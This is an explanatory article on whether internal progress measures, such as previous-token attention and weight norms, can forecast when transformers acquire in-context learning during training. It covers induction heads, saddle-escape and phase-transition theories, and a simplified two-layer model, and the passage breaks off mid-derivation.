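# Hidden progress measures that forecast the onset of in-context learning during training

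## What appears when in-context learning begins, and what would count as forecasting it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. At each training step, the network predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and an optimizer changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the loss on a token falls by 0.4 nats, the network now gives that token about one and a half times its earlier probability. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so researchers can later measure what the network could do at each of those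 points.

In-context learning (ICL) means using information in the prompt to predict better, with no change to the weights. The term has two senses. In the first, a user puts a few solved examples of a task in the prompt and the model does the next one. In the second, ICL is the fall in loss from early tokens to late ones in the same text, since a model that uses the earlier text predicts the later text better. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the second sense because it does not depend on a choice of task, though it cannot isolate any particular behavior.

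Transformers, the standard design for language models, gain most of their in-context learning ability in a short period early in training. Does anything inside the network change early and reliably enough to forecast when this will happen? People often conflate the claims that a signal precedes the change, predicts its timing, and causes it, but evidence for one claim can provide very little support for the other two.

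### The induction circuit

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to take a weighted average of information from those positions. The other main component, the MLP, processes each position separately.

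Suppose the text runs "A B ... A", where A and B are any two tokens, and the network has to predict what follows the second A. A good guess is B. Transformers usually get there with two heads in different layers, which together form the induction circuit:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At B's position it fetches the identity of A and writes it into the residual stream, which now holds both "this is B" and "A came before".
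2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A forms a query that matches any position with A before it. B's position matches, so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the second A's position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works on random strings as well as on prose. Olsson and colleagues traced its effect on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Once the circuit exists, the model is much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the paragraph. But it is worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

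One layer is not enough. A head's attention to a position depends only on what the two positions hold, and B's position holds nothing about A until another head has put it there. Olsson and colleagues turned this into an experiment. They let each head blend the key at position *j* with the key one place earlier,

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where σ(α) lies between 0 and 1 and training sets α. The change gives the network the previous-token step for free. One-layer models, which otherwise never gain much ICL, now gained it, and two-layer models gained it earlier than before.

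There is good evidence that the circuit matters in small models. Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all ICL. In a comment published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a replication that replaced a previous-token head's attention with a pattern that attends exactly one token back. This avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused.

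In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, reset everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again on other English text, which it learned faster than a model with random weights did. Then they copied only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a model with random weights. After 30 million words, this model showed 79% of the full head start, compared with 37% when six random heads replaced the circuit's six. The first layer matters because the previous-token head relies on a constant signal from that layer's MLP. Setting the MLP's output to zero reduced one such head's attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03.

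Induction heads don't work the same way in every model. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head then attends to the position after each copy. A forecast based on previous-token attention could miss this kind of circuit.

### The onset window of 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap stayed under 0.15 nats for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and then stayed there in both small and large models. The increase took up perhaps 1 to 2% of training for the large models. Induction heads appeared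 during the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump, the only place where it was not convex. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or show the bump.

The dates are specific to those training runs. Even in the same study, the small models changed at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) cites other runs in which the change came between 64 million and 2 billion tokens.

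The small models had 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps. The full-scale models had 14 or 15, each at about twice the step count of the one before. One of these fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next, in most of the models, at about 4.3 billion, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains a single checkpoint. That is too few to tell whether induction heads or in-context learning (ICL) came first. Olsson and colleagues noted that co-occurrence across 15 points in time is weak evidence. They also suggested a possible common cause, which is that the network may learn at this stage to combine layers in general, and that both induction heads and other sources of ICL follow from that.

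*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, still reports together that induction heads causally support ICL in attention-only models and that they emerge abruptly as ICL improves. The evidence for the first finding comes from removing heads at a given checkpoint, which shows that the network uses them at that point in training but not whether their formation determined when ICL appeared. The experiment with blended keys bears more directly on timing, since a change that made the circuit easier to build also made ICL appear earlier, but Olsson and colleagues considered it weak evidence for large models.

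### Four measures, several dates

The onset of in-context learning (ICL) is the training step or token count at which a stated measure of ICL first passes a stated threshold. Researchers use at least four measures.

| Measure | How to compute it | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| In-context score | Loss at the 50th token minus loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts | When the model makes any better use of earlier text |
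| Prefix-matching score | A head's average attention, on a repeated random sequence, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one | When a head attends to the right place |
| Copy advantage | Loss on the first copy of a random sequence minus loss on the second | When the model gives the right token more probability |
| Recall accuracy | Share of tokens in the second copy that the model ranks first | When the right token overtakes every other |

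The last three use random tokens because knowledge of ordinary language is no help there. For a sequence of *n* tokens followed by its copy, the prefix-matching score of head *h* is

$$\mathrm{PS}_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{n < i \le 2n}\; a_h(i,\; i-n+1),$$

where $a_h(i,j)$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. The token at *i* also stood at *i − n*, and the one after it, at *i − n + 1*, is what the head should copy. Fittschen and colleagues run 16 such sequences of 128 tokens each. Chance there is about 0.008, and they count a head as an induction head above 0.3. The same run yields the previous-token score, a head's average attention to the immediately preceding token, for which they require 0.5.

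These measures can rise at different times. A head can attend to the right place before it copies strongly enough to change the prediction, so the prefix-matching score can rise before the others. Recall accuracy tends to lag because it doesn't change until the right token ranks first, even if that token climbs from last place among 50,257 candidates to second. In a 125-million-parameter model, Aoyama and colleagues found that prefix matching and the average rank of the right token rose abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy rising slightly later. The in-context score is the broadest of the four and the hardest to interpret, because it includes every way a model can benefit from earlier text.

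A second choice is which point on the curve to call the onset, and a claim about lead time means little unless that choice is stated. The onset can be the point of steepest slope or the first crossing of a threshold. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments (flat, rising, flat) and use the joint between the first two. Suppose a score stays flat until step 5,000, climbs in an S-shape and levels off at step 6,000. The joint falls near 5,000, the steepest slope near 5,500 and the crossing of a high threshold perhaps at 5,800. An alarm at step 4,900 then has a lead time of about 100, 600 or 900 steps, depending on which point is used.

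*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) at first dated onset by the step at which a run reached 50% of its own maximum, but dropped the rule after it failed twice. The rule is fragile because it depends on the maximum, and in one series of public checkpoints a late outlier was enough to break it. As an invented example, suppose a run levels off at a copy advantage of 10 nats. The threshold is then 5, which the run crosses during the real rise. A single stray reading of 24 late in training raises the threshold to 12, which the plateau never reaches, so the onset moves to the stray reading.

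The rule also can't be applied until a run is over, because the run's maximum isn't known before then. And since every run has a maximum, the rule assigns an onset even to runs that never learn to copy, which makes it impossible to count false alarms. Howe instead uses a fixed threshold, a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.

Absolute thresholds can also hide steady progress. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) gives an example from small transformers that must get every bit in an output block right. The study dates success by the first epoch (one pass through the training data) at which 80% of blocks are correct. Twenty epochs earlier, an average of 39% of blocks were already correct, and accuracy on single bits had been rising too. In a case like this, a finer measure of the outputs gives early warning without requiring a look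 at the network's internals.

### Hidden progress measures

The idea of a hidden progress measure comes from a case where the networks' outputs showed almost no sign of progress. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied the sparse parity problem. The input is a random string of *n* signs, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of *k* of them, and the network has to learn which *k*. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 candidate sets. A guess with two of the three positions right matches the label exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. Most of the networks stayed at chance accuracy for a long time and then suddenly solved the problem.

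Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that this is blind search followed by luck. Blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million trials did. Runs that started from the same weights also finished at similar times even when trained on different data, so the initial weights determined much of the timing.

The gradient, meaning the direction in which training pushes the weights, explains why. Take a single neuron that outputs the sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, with every weight starting at 1. Under a simple loss that rewards agreement with the label, the average gradient on weight *i* is

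$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\chi_S(x)\; x_i\; \mathbf{1}\big[\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\big]\Big],$$

where $\chi_S(x)$ is the label, the product of the signs in the hidden set *S*. If position *i* belongs to *S*, then $x_i$ occurs twice in the product and cancels, which leaves a product of *k* − 1 signs. If it does not, the product has *k* + 1 signs. The gradient thus measures how strongly the bracketed condition, "at least as many pluses as minuses", correlates with products of different lengths. These correlations are Fourier coefficients, and the shorter products have the larger ones, by a margin of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Barak and colleagues call this margin a Fourier gap. Because of it, training pushes the relevant weights a little harder than the rest while accuracy remains at chance.

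They also proved that, for an idealized network that multiplies *k* linear functions, continuous-time training spends nearly all its time before convergence at an error of 49% or more. To reveal the hidden movement, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, $\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert_\infty$, which grows gradually while the loss stays flat. They also plotted this measure for a network trained on noise, where it followed a different course. That comparison is an early version of a check for false alarms.

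Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found their measures by taking a finished network apart. A one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from 30% of all possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly, but only after about 10,000 epochs did it get the unseen pairs right, a delay known as grokking. The finished network treats each number as an angle. It combines the angles of *a* and *b* and gives each candidate answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

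$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

for five key frequencies *k*. The waves line up at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues built two measures from this. For restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the five frequencies, which shows how well the angle method would do alone. For excluded loss, they deleted those frequencies and tested on the training pairs, which shows how much the network still relies on memorization. The network memorized until epoch 1,400. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Weight decay, a constant pressure toward smaller weights, then removed the memorized solution, and the test loss dropped.

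So the circuit was forming for about 8,000 epochs before the ability appeared. This is strong evidence of hidden progress, but it falls short as a forecast because Nanda and colleagues read the five frequencies off the final network. Someone watching at epoch 3,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict "when the phase transition will happen ex ante".

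The two studies also define "progress measure" differently. Barak and colleagues define it as a function of the network's state that predicts the time to success. Nanda and colleagues define it as a measure that precedes the transition, varies more smoothly and has a causal link to it. The second definition, now the usual one, does not require the measure to predict when the transition will happen.

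ICL is a better case for forecasting than modular addition in one respect. Researchers know the induction circuit before a run begins, so they can fix the measurement in advance. They cannot know which heads will form the circuit. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialized network body three times, with different vocabularies and data order, the three runs had no previous-token head and no induction head in common. But the random-token test scores every head, so researchers only need to follow the highest score. Previous-token attention, the first half of the circuit, is the most studied candidate progress measure.

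### Detection and forecast

A leading indicator moves before onset, whether or not it helps cause it, while a coincident indicator moves only during onset. The prefix-matching score was a coincident indicator at the resolution Olsson and colleagues had for their large models. More frequent measurements might or might not show it moving before onset.

A forecast must come before onset, and early enough to be useful. The second requirement is easy to overlook because a late alarm can score very well on other measures. Suppose an alarm goes off when the copy advantage reaches 1 nat, and onset is at 2 nats. Across a set of runs, the correlation between alarm times and onset times will be close to 1, but the alarm will only have detected a change already in progress. Howe therefore insists on reporting both how well the alarm ranks the runs and its lead time.

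A forecast should also give the training step at which it expects the onset, with a margin of error. About nine in ten 90% intervals should contain the onset. Intervals can meet that standard just by being wide, or because every run changes at nearly the same step, so the indicator also has to beat a guess of the same step for every run.

False alarms are the hardest part to measure because nearly every transformer with two or more layers develops ICL in ordinary training. Researchers therefore have to create blocked runs, in which the induction circuit cannot form, and count how often the alarm goes off anyway. Howe caps the false alarm rate at 5% and requires at least five blocked runs on each side of any split between tuning and testing. Five is still a small sample, since an alarm that misfires in 45% of blocked runs would still make no errors in five of them about one time in twenty.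 Runs that stopped too soon need separate treatment because an alarm in one of them may have been right.

Finally, the alarm must work on runs that were not used to set it up, because a threshold adjusted after seeing the results can always be made to fit them. In the strictest test, researchers fix every constant beforehand, train new models and score them once. According to Howe, earlier work on warning signs never reported lead time at a controlled false-alarm rate, though scored forecasts of ICL now exist.

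None of these tests can establish whether the indicator causes ICL. If both result from a third development, such as the general ability to combine layers, the indicator can still forecast ICL accurately as long as the two remain correlated. A new architecture or a different kind of training text might break that correlation, and the indicator's past accuracy could not be used to predict this. Testing for causation requires blocking the indicator or making it appear earlier in training, then checking whether the onset of ICL shifts.

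## Why can the loss stay flat while a circuit is being built?

Forecasting in-context learning (ICL) is possible only if something inside the network changes before ICL appears. Theorists have two explanations for a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss, and only one requires such a change. If training is escaping from a saddle point, some weights grow throughout the plateau, and extrapolating their growth gives an estimate of when the loss will drop. If the network is undergoing a first-order phase transition, the best solution switches abruptly from one attention pattern to another, and nothing needs to change gradually beforehand. Both explanations come from studies of networks much simpler than a language model.

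### Escape from a saddle

The two halves of the induction circuit depend on each other. Improving one head does little for the loss while the other is close to useless. The smallest model with this property has two weights, *u* and *v*, whose product should equal 1:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-uv)^2.$$

When both weights are zero, changing either one alone leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change them. This point is a saddle rather than a minimum, because the loss falls if the weights increase together and rises if they move in opposite directions.

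Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Here it gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(1-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(1-uv).$$

Suppose both weights start at 0.001. They stay equal, so *du/dt = u(1 − u²)*. While *u* is small this is almost exactly *du/dt = u*, which means exponential growth. The full solution is

$$u(t)^2 = \frac{1}{1+(u_0^{-2}-1)\,e^{-2t}}, \qquad u_0 = 0.001.$$

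| Time | *u* | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 3.45 | 0.031 | 99.8% |
| 5.45 | 0.23 | 90% |
| 6.47 | 0.54 | 50% |
| 7.29 | 0.83 | 10% |

By time 3.45, *u* has grown more than 31-fold, but the loss has fallen by only 0.2% because it depends on the product *uv*, which is still about 0.001. The loss reaches half its starting value near time 6.5. Most of the drop, from 90% to 10% of the starting value, takes less than two units of time.

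On an ordinary graph, *u* also looks flat for the first half of the wait. On a logarithmic scale, it rises in a straight line with slope 1 from the beginning, since ln *u* ≈ ln 0.001 + *t*. Someone who measured *u* at times 1 and 2, and knew that the loss halves when *u* reaches 0.54, could extend this line and forecast that the loss would halve at time 6.29. It actually halves at 6.47, because growth slows as the product approaches 1.

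This forecast needs the growth rate and the size at which the loss drops. The growth rate can be measured during the run, but that size has to come from theory or earlier runs. The starting size also affects the timing. If *u* and *v* start at 0.0001, the same drop comes 2.3 units later.

### Plateaus and drops in linear attention

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simplified form of attention behaves in much the same way. The networks in the paper learn regression from the prompt. Each prompt contains *N* example pairs $(x_n, y_n)$, where $x_n$ is a list of *D* numbers and $y_n = w^\top x_n$, followed by a new input $x_q$ whose output the network must predict. The vector *w* is new in every prompt, so memorizing old ones doesn't help.

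Ordinary attention turns match scores into attention weights with a function called softmax. Linear attention leaves this step out, which makes the mathematics tractable. The network's prediction becomes

$$\hat y_q = \sum_i v_i\,\beta^\top U_i\,x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac1N\sum_n y_n x_n,$$

where *i* runs over the heads, $v_i$ is a head's value weight and $U_i$ is a matrix that merges its key and query weights. Each head multiplies two trained quantities, like *u* and *v* above. Zhang and colleagues proved that this model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one saddle, at zero, and a set of equally good best solutions. From small starting weights, the loss has a single plateau and a single drop.

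When the input features are independent and have equal variance, they could solve the whole time course. The prediction is $\sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, with

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt D\,t/\tau}}{\left(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt D\,t/\tau}-1\right)+\sqrt D/w_{\text{init}}^2}.$$

Here τ sets the time scale and $w_{\text{init}}$ is the initial norm (overall size) of a layer's weights. With one feature and a very long prompt, this formula is exactly the worked example, and σ is the product *uv*. For other inputs there is no full solution, but Zhang and colleagues derived the approximate length of the plateau:

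$$t_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}},$$

where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In this model, one could therefore work out the date before training starts.

During the plateau, the logarithm of the weights' squared norm rises linearly, although the norm itself remains tiny. The weights also change direction. In simulations, the key-query weights of all the heads aligned with the correlation between the target and the input features while the loss was still flat, and grew to a noticeable size only later, as the loss fell. A raw weight norm could therefore look flat during the plateau even though its logarithm and the weights' direction were informative.

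### A different growth law with separate keys and queries

Real transformers store key and query weights separately. In the simplest model with separate weights that Zhang and colleagues studied, the matrix $U_i$ becomes $k_i q_i^\top$, the product of a key vector and a query vector, so each head now multiplies three trained quantities.

The loss then falls in *D* steps instead of one. In one experiment, the inputs had four independent directions of variation, with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss dropped four times, by approximately those amounts in that order, with a plateau before each drop. At each drop, one head grew and its key and query vectors lined up with the next direction. Between drops, the network did regression in the prompt using only the directions learned so far. Different thresholds for the onset of ICL could pick out different drops.

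The growth law changes as well. While a head is small, the size *v* of its weights follows

$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} \approx \lambda^2 v^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{v(t)} \approx \frac{1}{v(0)} - \frac{\lambda^2 t}{\tau},$$

where λ is the variance along the direction being learned. Now 1/*v* is the quantity that moves in a straight line, and the drop comes when it gets close to zero. Starting from the same size, a direction with a variance of 0.1 takes 16 times as long as one with a variance of 0.4.

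Assuming the wrong growth law can make a forecast badly wrong. Take λ = τ = 1 and *v*(0) = 0.001. At time 500, *v* has doubled to 0.002. Someone who assumed exponential growth would extend the line for ln *v* and expect *v* to reach 1 at about time 5,000. But 1/*v* has already fallen from 1,000 to 500, and extending that line correctly puts the drop at about time 1,000.

The law also determines how much the starting weights matter. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds a fixed delay if the weights are merged, but makes the first plateau about ten times as long if they are separate. The timing of later drops is harder to predict because it depends on how large the remaining heads have become by then. Zhang and colleagues found that this timing varied more between runs with different random starting weights.

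Giving each head several key-query pairs removes some of the plateaus. With eight input directions, the loss had eight plateaus when each head had one pair, but only two obvious ones when each head had four. The pairs in a head share a value weight, and once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs learn quickly.

### How far the saddle explanation extends

When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments with softmax attention, the loss again dropped once with merged weights and several times with separate weights. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies the same kind of saddle-to-saddle movement in multi-head softmax attention, on a task where some earlier positions matter more than others. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), formal results exist for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific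 data, but establishing this behavior throughout the training of deeper networks is an open problem.

Starting weights in practice are often larger than the theory assumes. When Zhang and colleagues increased them, the plateaus became shorter, and with the largest weights the loss fell from the start. They suggest that practical networks often fall between these two behaviors, and that the emergence of induction heads in language models looks like a mixture of them. Random noise in training also helps a network leave a saddle, though *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that time spent near saddles can still dominate training.

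The optimizer is probably a bigger problem for extrapolation. These growth laws assume gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still take a full-sized step. In the two-weight example, an idealized Adam would increase *u* at a constant rate. This is an inference from how Adam works, but it means nobody should assume a logarithmic law for a real run without first checking it on other runs.

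Some weights can stay small during a plateau while others grow. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes a model in which the query and key weights stay close to their tiny starting values in the first stage of training, while two other weight matrices grow and take on a simple structure. The query and key weights barely move because their gradient vanishes, to first order, when all the weights are near zero. A progress measure based on attention would therefore not detect this stage.

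Small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks provide more direct evidence. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that attention moved toward its final pattern during the plateau, before performance jumped. Intervening on the attention pattern substantially changed the plateau's length, so slow learning of attention partly caused the delay. During the plateau, the networks often had a partial solution, but they also tended to repeat the same token in their outputs, and their internal vectors for different tokens were nearly parallel. The repetition and parallel vectors also appeared early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with public checkpoints. This resemblance between the plateaus does not show that attention determines when ICL emerges in those models.

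A sharp drop in the loss can also come from many gradual changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads slowly became more like induction heads, and their contributions added up to an abrupt change. It adds that researchers have not fully established how head specialization relates to saddles in realistic transformers.

### Phases of attention

The other explanation borrows its terms from physics. A phase is a regime with characteristic behavior, and an order parameter is a number that distinguishes one phase from another. For iron, the order parameter is magnetization, which is zero when the iron is hot and nonzero when it is cool. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that moves the system between phases.

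*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to the copy subcircuit, the previous-token step of the induction circuit. The network has one layer and one head. It receives 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five and must output the previous token at each position. The control parameter is *P*, the number of training sequences.

Their theory is Bayesian, so it concerns which attention patterns are most probable given the data. The prior, which describes the network before it has seen any data, favors patterns that small weights can produce. The data favor patterns that predict the right tokens. Together they give a posterior probability for each attention matrix *G*,

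$$p(G\mid\text{data}) \propto e^{-S(G)}.$$

The function *S* works like a landscape in which the most probable pattern is at the lowest point. Because the task has a lot of symmetry, Lavie and colleagues could reduce the whole matrix to two numbers:

$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L}.$$

Here *L* is the sequence length, **1** is a matrix of ones that spreads attention evenly over all positions, and *G*\* attends only to the previous token. The order parameters are $c_1$, the strength of uniform pooling, and $c_G$, the strength of previous-token copying.

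### First-order and second-order transitions

In a second-order transition, the order parameter leaves zero continuously. A standard example, with order parameter *m*, is

$$S(m) = \frac r2\,m^2 + \frac14\,m^4.$$

Suppose *r* falls as the amount of data grows. While *r* is positive, the lowest point is at *m* = 0. Once *r* is negative, the lowest points are at ±√(−*r*), so at *r* = −0.01 the order parameter *m* has only reached 0.1. Just before *r* reaches zero, the bottom of the valley becomes almost flat. Random disturbances then push *m* further from zero, and these growing fluctuations are an early warning of the change.

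In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. This requires two valleys, as in

$$S(m) = \frac r2\,m^2 - \frac14\,m^4 + \frac16\,m^6.$$

As *r* falls, a valley away from zero gets deeper. At *r* = 3/16 it is as deep as the valley at zero, and the lowest point jumps from *m* = 0 to *m* ≈ 0.87. The valley at zero has not yet flattened, so fluctuations inside it may not show that the other valley has become the deepest.

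Lavie and colleagues found a first-order transition for softmax attention. Softmax makes each position's attention sum to 1, so more copying means less pooling, and a single order parameter is enough to describe both. Near 300 training sequences, the lowest point jumps from roughly uniform attention to copying, and the loss drops sharply.

Linear attention first goes through a second-order transition, in which pooling rises continuously from zero. The theoretical value for the paper's main setup is about 23 sequences, but the paper's account of the experiments gives a value near 100. Copying then gradually replaces pooling, starting at roughly 300 to 400 sequences. This later change is a crossover, which means it is smooth and may be quick, but has no true jump or critical point.

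Lavie and colleagues tested the theory by training ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They used Adam, and then a noisy form of training that samples from the posterior. The results of both methods closely matched the predicted order parameters. With linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck in worse solutions, and the researchers excluded these runs based on their loss. Every softmax run reached the best solution.

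The jump at 300 sequences can't be converted into a training step. Each point on the curve describes separate networks trained on a fixed number of sequences, *P*, and the theory describes where such a network should end up, not how long training takes to get there. Although a language model usually sees new text at every step, the amount it has seen can't be treated as *P*, because a model partway through training hasn't settled into the best solution for that text.

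### What each theory implies for early warning

If ICL starts with an escape from a saddle, it should be possible to predict its onset well before the loss moves. Zhang and colleagues' equations suggest tracking the logarithm or reciprocal of a weight norm, or the direction of the weights. The same reasoning should apply to the previous-token score, though this is an inference. Evenly spread attention already gives the previous token some weight, so the useful quantity is the excess over that baseline. Early in a plateau, the excess would be very small, and measurement noise could hide it. Measurements on real checkpoints are needed to determine whether norms and attention scores give useful warning in practice.

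Lavie and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion for softmax attention. They call the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", because the order parameter gives no signal before the jump. Their theory doesn't support a claim this strong about forecasting a training run. In their appendix, they claim only that a smooth precursor need not exist in the order parameter. The jump is also perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, and it becomes more gradual in a finite one.

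Even a jump without any precursor can be predicted from the settings of a run, without measuring anything inside the network. Lavie and colleagues derived a formula for the amount of data at which softmax attention switches to copying. This amount grows roughly as *L* ln²*L*, where *L* is the sequence length, and the formula matched their experiments across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes.

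Judging from their equations, the two theories also seem compatible. The phase transition determines which attention pattern is best for a given amount of data, and the saddle determines how long training takes to find it. A softmax network trained on 800 sequences still starts with nearly uniform attention and has to change its weights to learn to copy. Those weights could grow gradually throughout the plateau, even though the best solution changes abruptly as the dataset grows.

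The onset is harder to forecast if a training run gets trapped in the old valley after another has become deeper. Random noise might eventually push the run out, and the timing would then be largely a matter of chance. Or the old valley might disappear as training continues, and its flattening beforehand could give some warning. Repeated runs could help tell these cases apart from escape from a saddle, where the starting weights should determine much of the timing. In the sparse parity runs of Barak and colleagues, the timing did depend largely on the starting weights, which fits the saddle explanation.

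For second-order transitions, the natural warning sign is a rise in fluctuations, such as more variation in the previous-token score between nearby checkpoints. Lavie and colleagues saw larger fluctuations in their noisy training of linear attention, between about 300 and 600 sequences, but this was during the crossover to copying. Their theory also predicts a first-order transition for softmax attention, which standard language models use.

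It's unclear whether that prediction holds for a full induction circuit. Lavie and colleagues rewarded their network directly for copying the previous token, whereas in a language model the reward for building a previous-token head depends on the state of the induction head that reads its output. Lavie and colleagues say the most natural next step is to study a two-layer transformer, in particular to find out whether the second layer changes the type of transition.

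## Which part of the induction circuit forms first in simplified models?

The parts of the induction circuit can form at different times in a two-layer model, and any part that forms early could be a leading indicator of in-context learning. Previous-token attention forms first in some analyses of such models and last in others, mostly because some training schedules fix the order in advance.

Three numbers describe the circuit in these models:

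| Symbol | Name | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| α | Previous-token strength | How strongly a first-layer head prefers the position just before |
| β | Matching strength | How strongly a second-layer head prefers positions whose preceding token matches the current one |
| γ | Output strength | How strongly the token that the second head fetches affects the prediction |

The first two act on match scores before softmax, so they are not attention weights. If a head can also attend to *n* other positions, the preceding position gets a share of $e^\alpha/(e^\alpha+n)$. With *n* = 62, this share is 1.6% at α = 0 and 2.6% at α = 0.5, and it doesn't reach 50% until α ≈ 4.1. Previous-token strength can therefore grow for a long time before the previous-token score rises much.

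### Early guessing in Reddy's task

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained small networks on prompts made of *N* items, each followed by its label, and then a target item whose label the network had to predict. Each item is a noisy copy of a class vector, and each class has one of *L* possible labels. At least one item in the prompt belongs to the target's class. A network can succeed by memorizing the label of every class, or by finding the matching item in the prompt and copying its label. To measure the copying ability alone, Reddy tested the networks on new classes with randomly assigned labels. In the experiments on timing, the training data included many prompts of this kind, which made in-context learning appear sooner.

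The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Its accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first and then jumped to nearly 100%. Before the jump, neither layer's attention had any clear structure. Reddy followed four progress measures in six runs with different random seeds:

| Measure | Definition | When it rose |
|---|---|---|
| Item-label association | A token's first-layer attention to the token before it | At the jump |
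| Target-item-label association | The target's second-layer attention to the correct label | At the jump |
| Context-label accuracy | The probability that the network predicts some label from the prompt | During the slow phase |
| Target-labels association | The target's total second-layer attention to all the labels in the prompt | During the slow phase |

The first measure is a previous-token score, and the second is close to a prefix-matching score. In these runs, both changed as in-context learning emerged. Earlier, the network learned to guess among the labels in the prompt. With 32 possible labels and 8 in the prompt, this raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

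Two of the measures rose early, so Reddy tested whether either one helped cause the jump. He used a smaller model in which three numbers determine all the attention: α, β and a third that directs the target's attention toward labels in general. This model showed the same abrupt change, but sooner. When Reddy fixed the third number at zero, the target could no longer favor labels as a group, but both halves of the circuit still appeared abruptly. The target's attention to labels is therefore a leading indicator of the jump but not necessary for it.

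Removing the guessing phase had a much larger effect. Reddy set *L* = *N*, so every prompt contained each label exactly once, and guessing among the labels in the prompt was no better than guessing among all labels. Only two of six runs then learned in context. The other four changed slowly and settled on a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn reliably in this setting. Early guessing seems to help the circuit form without being strictly necessary, although six runs is a small sample.

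### Why output strength moves first

Reddy explained these results with a simplified loss. For a prompt with one matching item, it is

$$\mathcal L = \ln\!\Big[1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}\Big],$$

$$z=\gamma\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad z'=\gamma\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad y=\beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. The fraction in *y* is the correct label's first-layer attention to its own item. Reddy uses *N* as a typical number of competing tokens.
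2. Multiplying by β gives *y*, the score for a match between the target and that item.
3. The fraction in *z′* is the target's second-layer attention to the correct label, out of 2*N* + 1 tokens.
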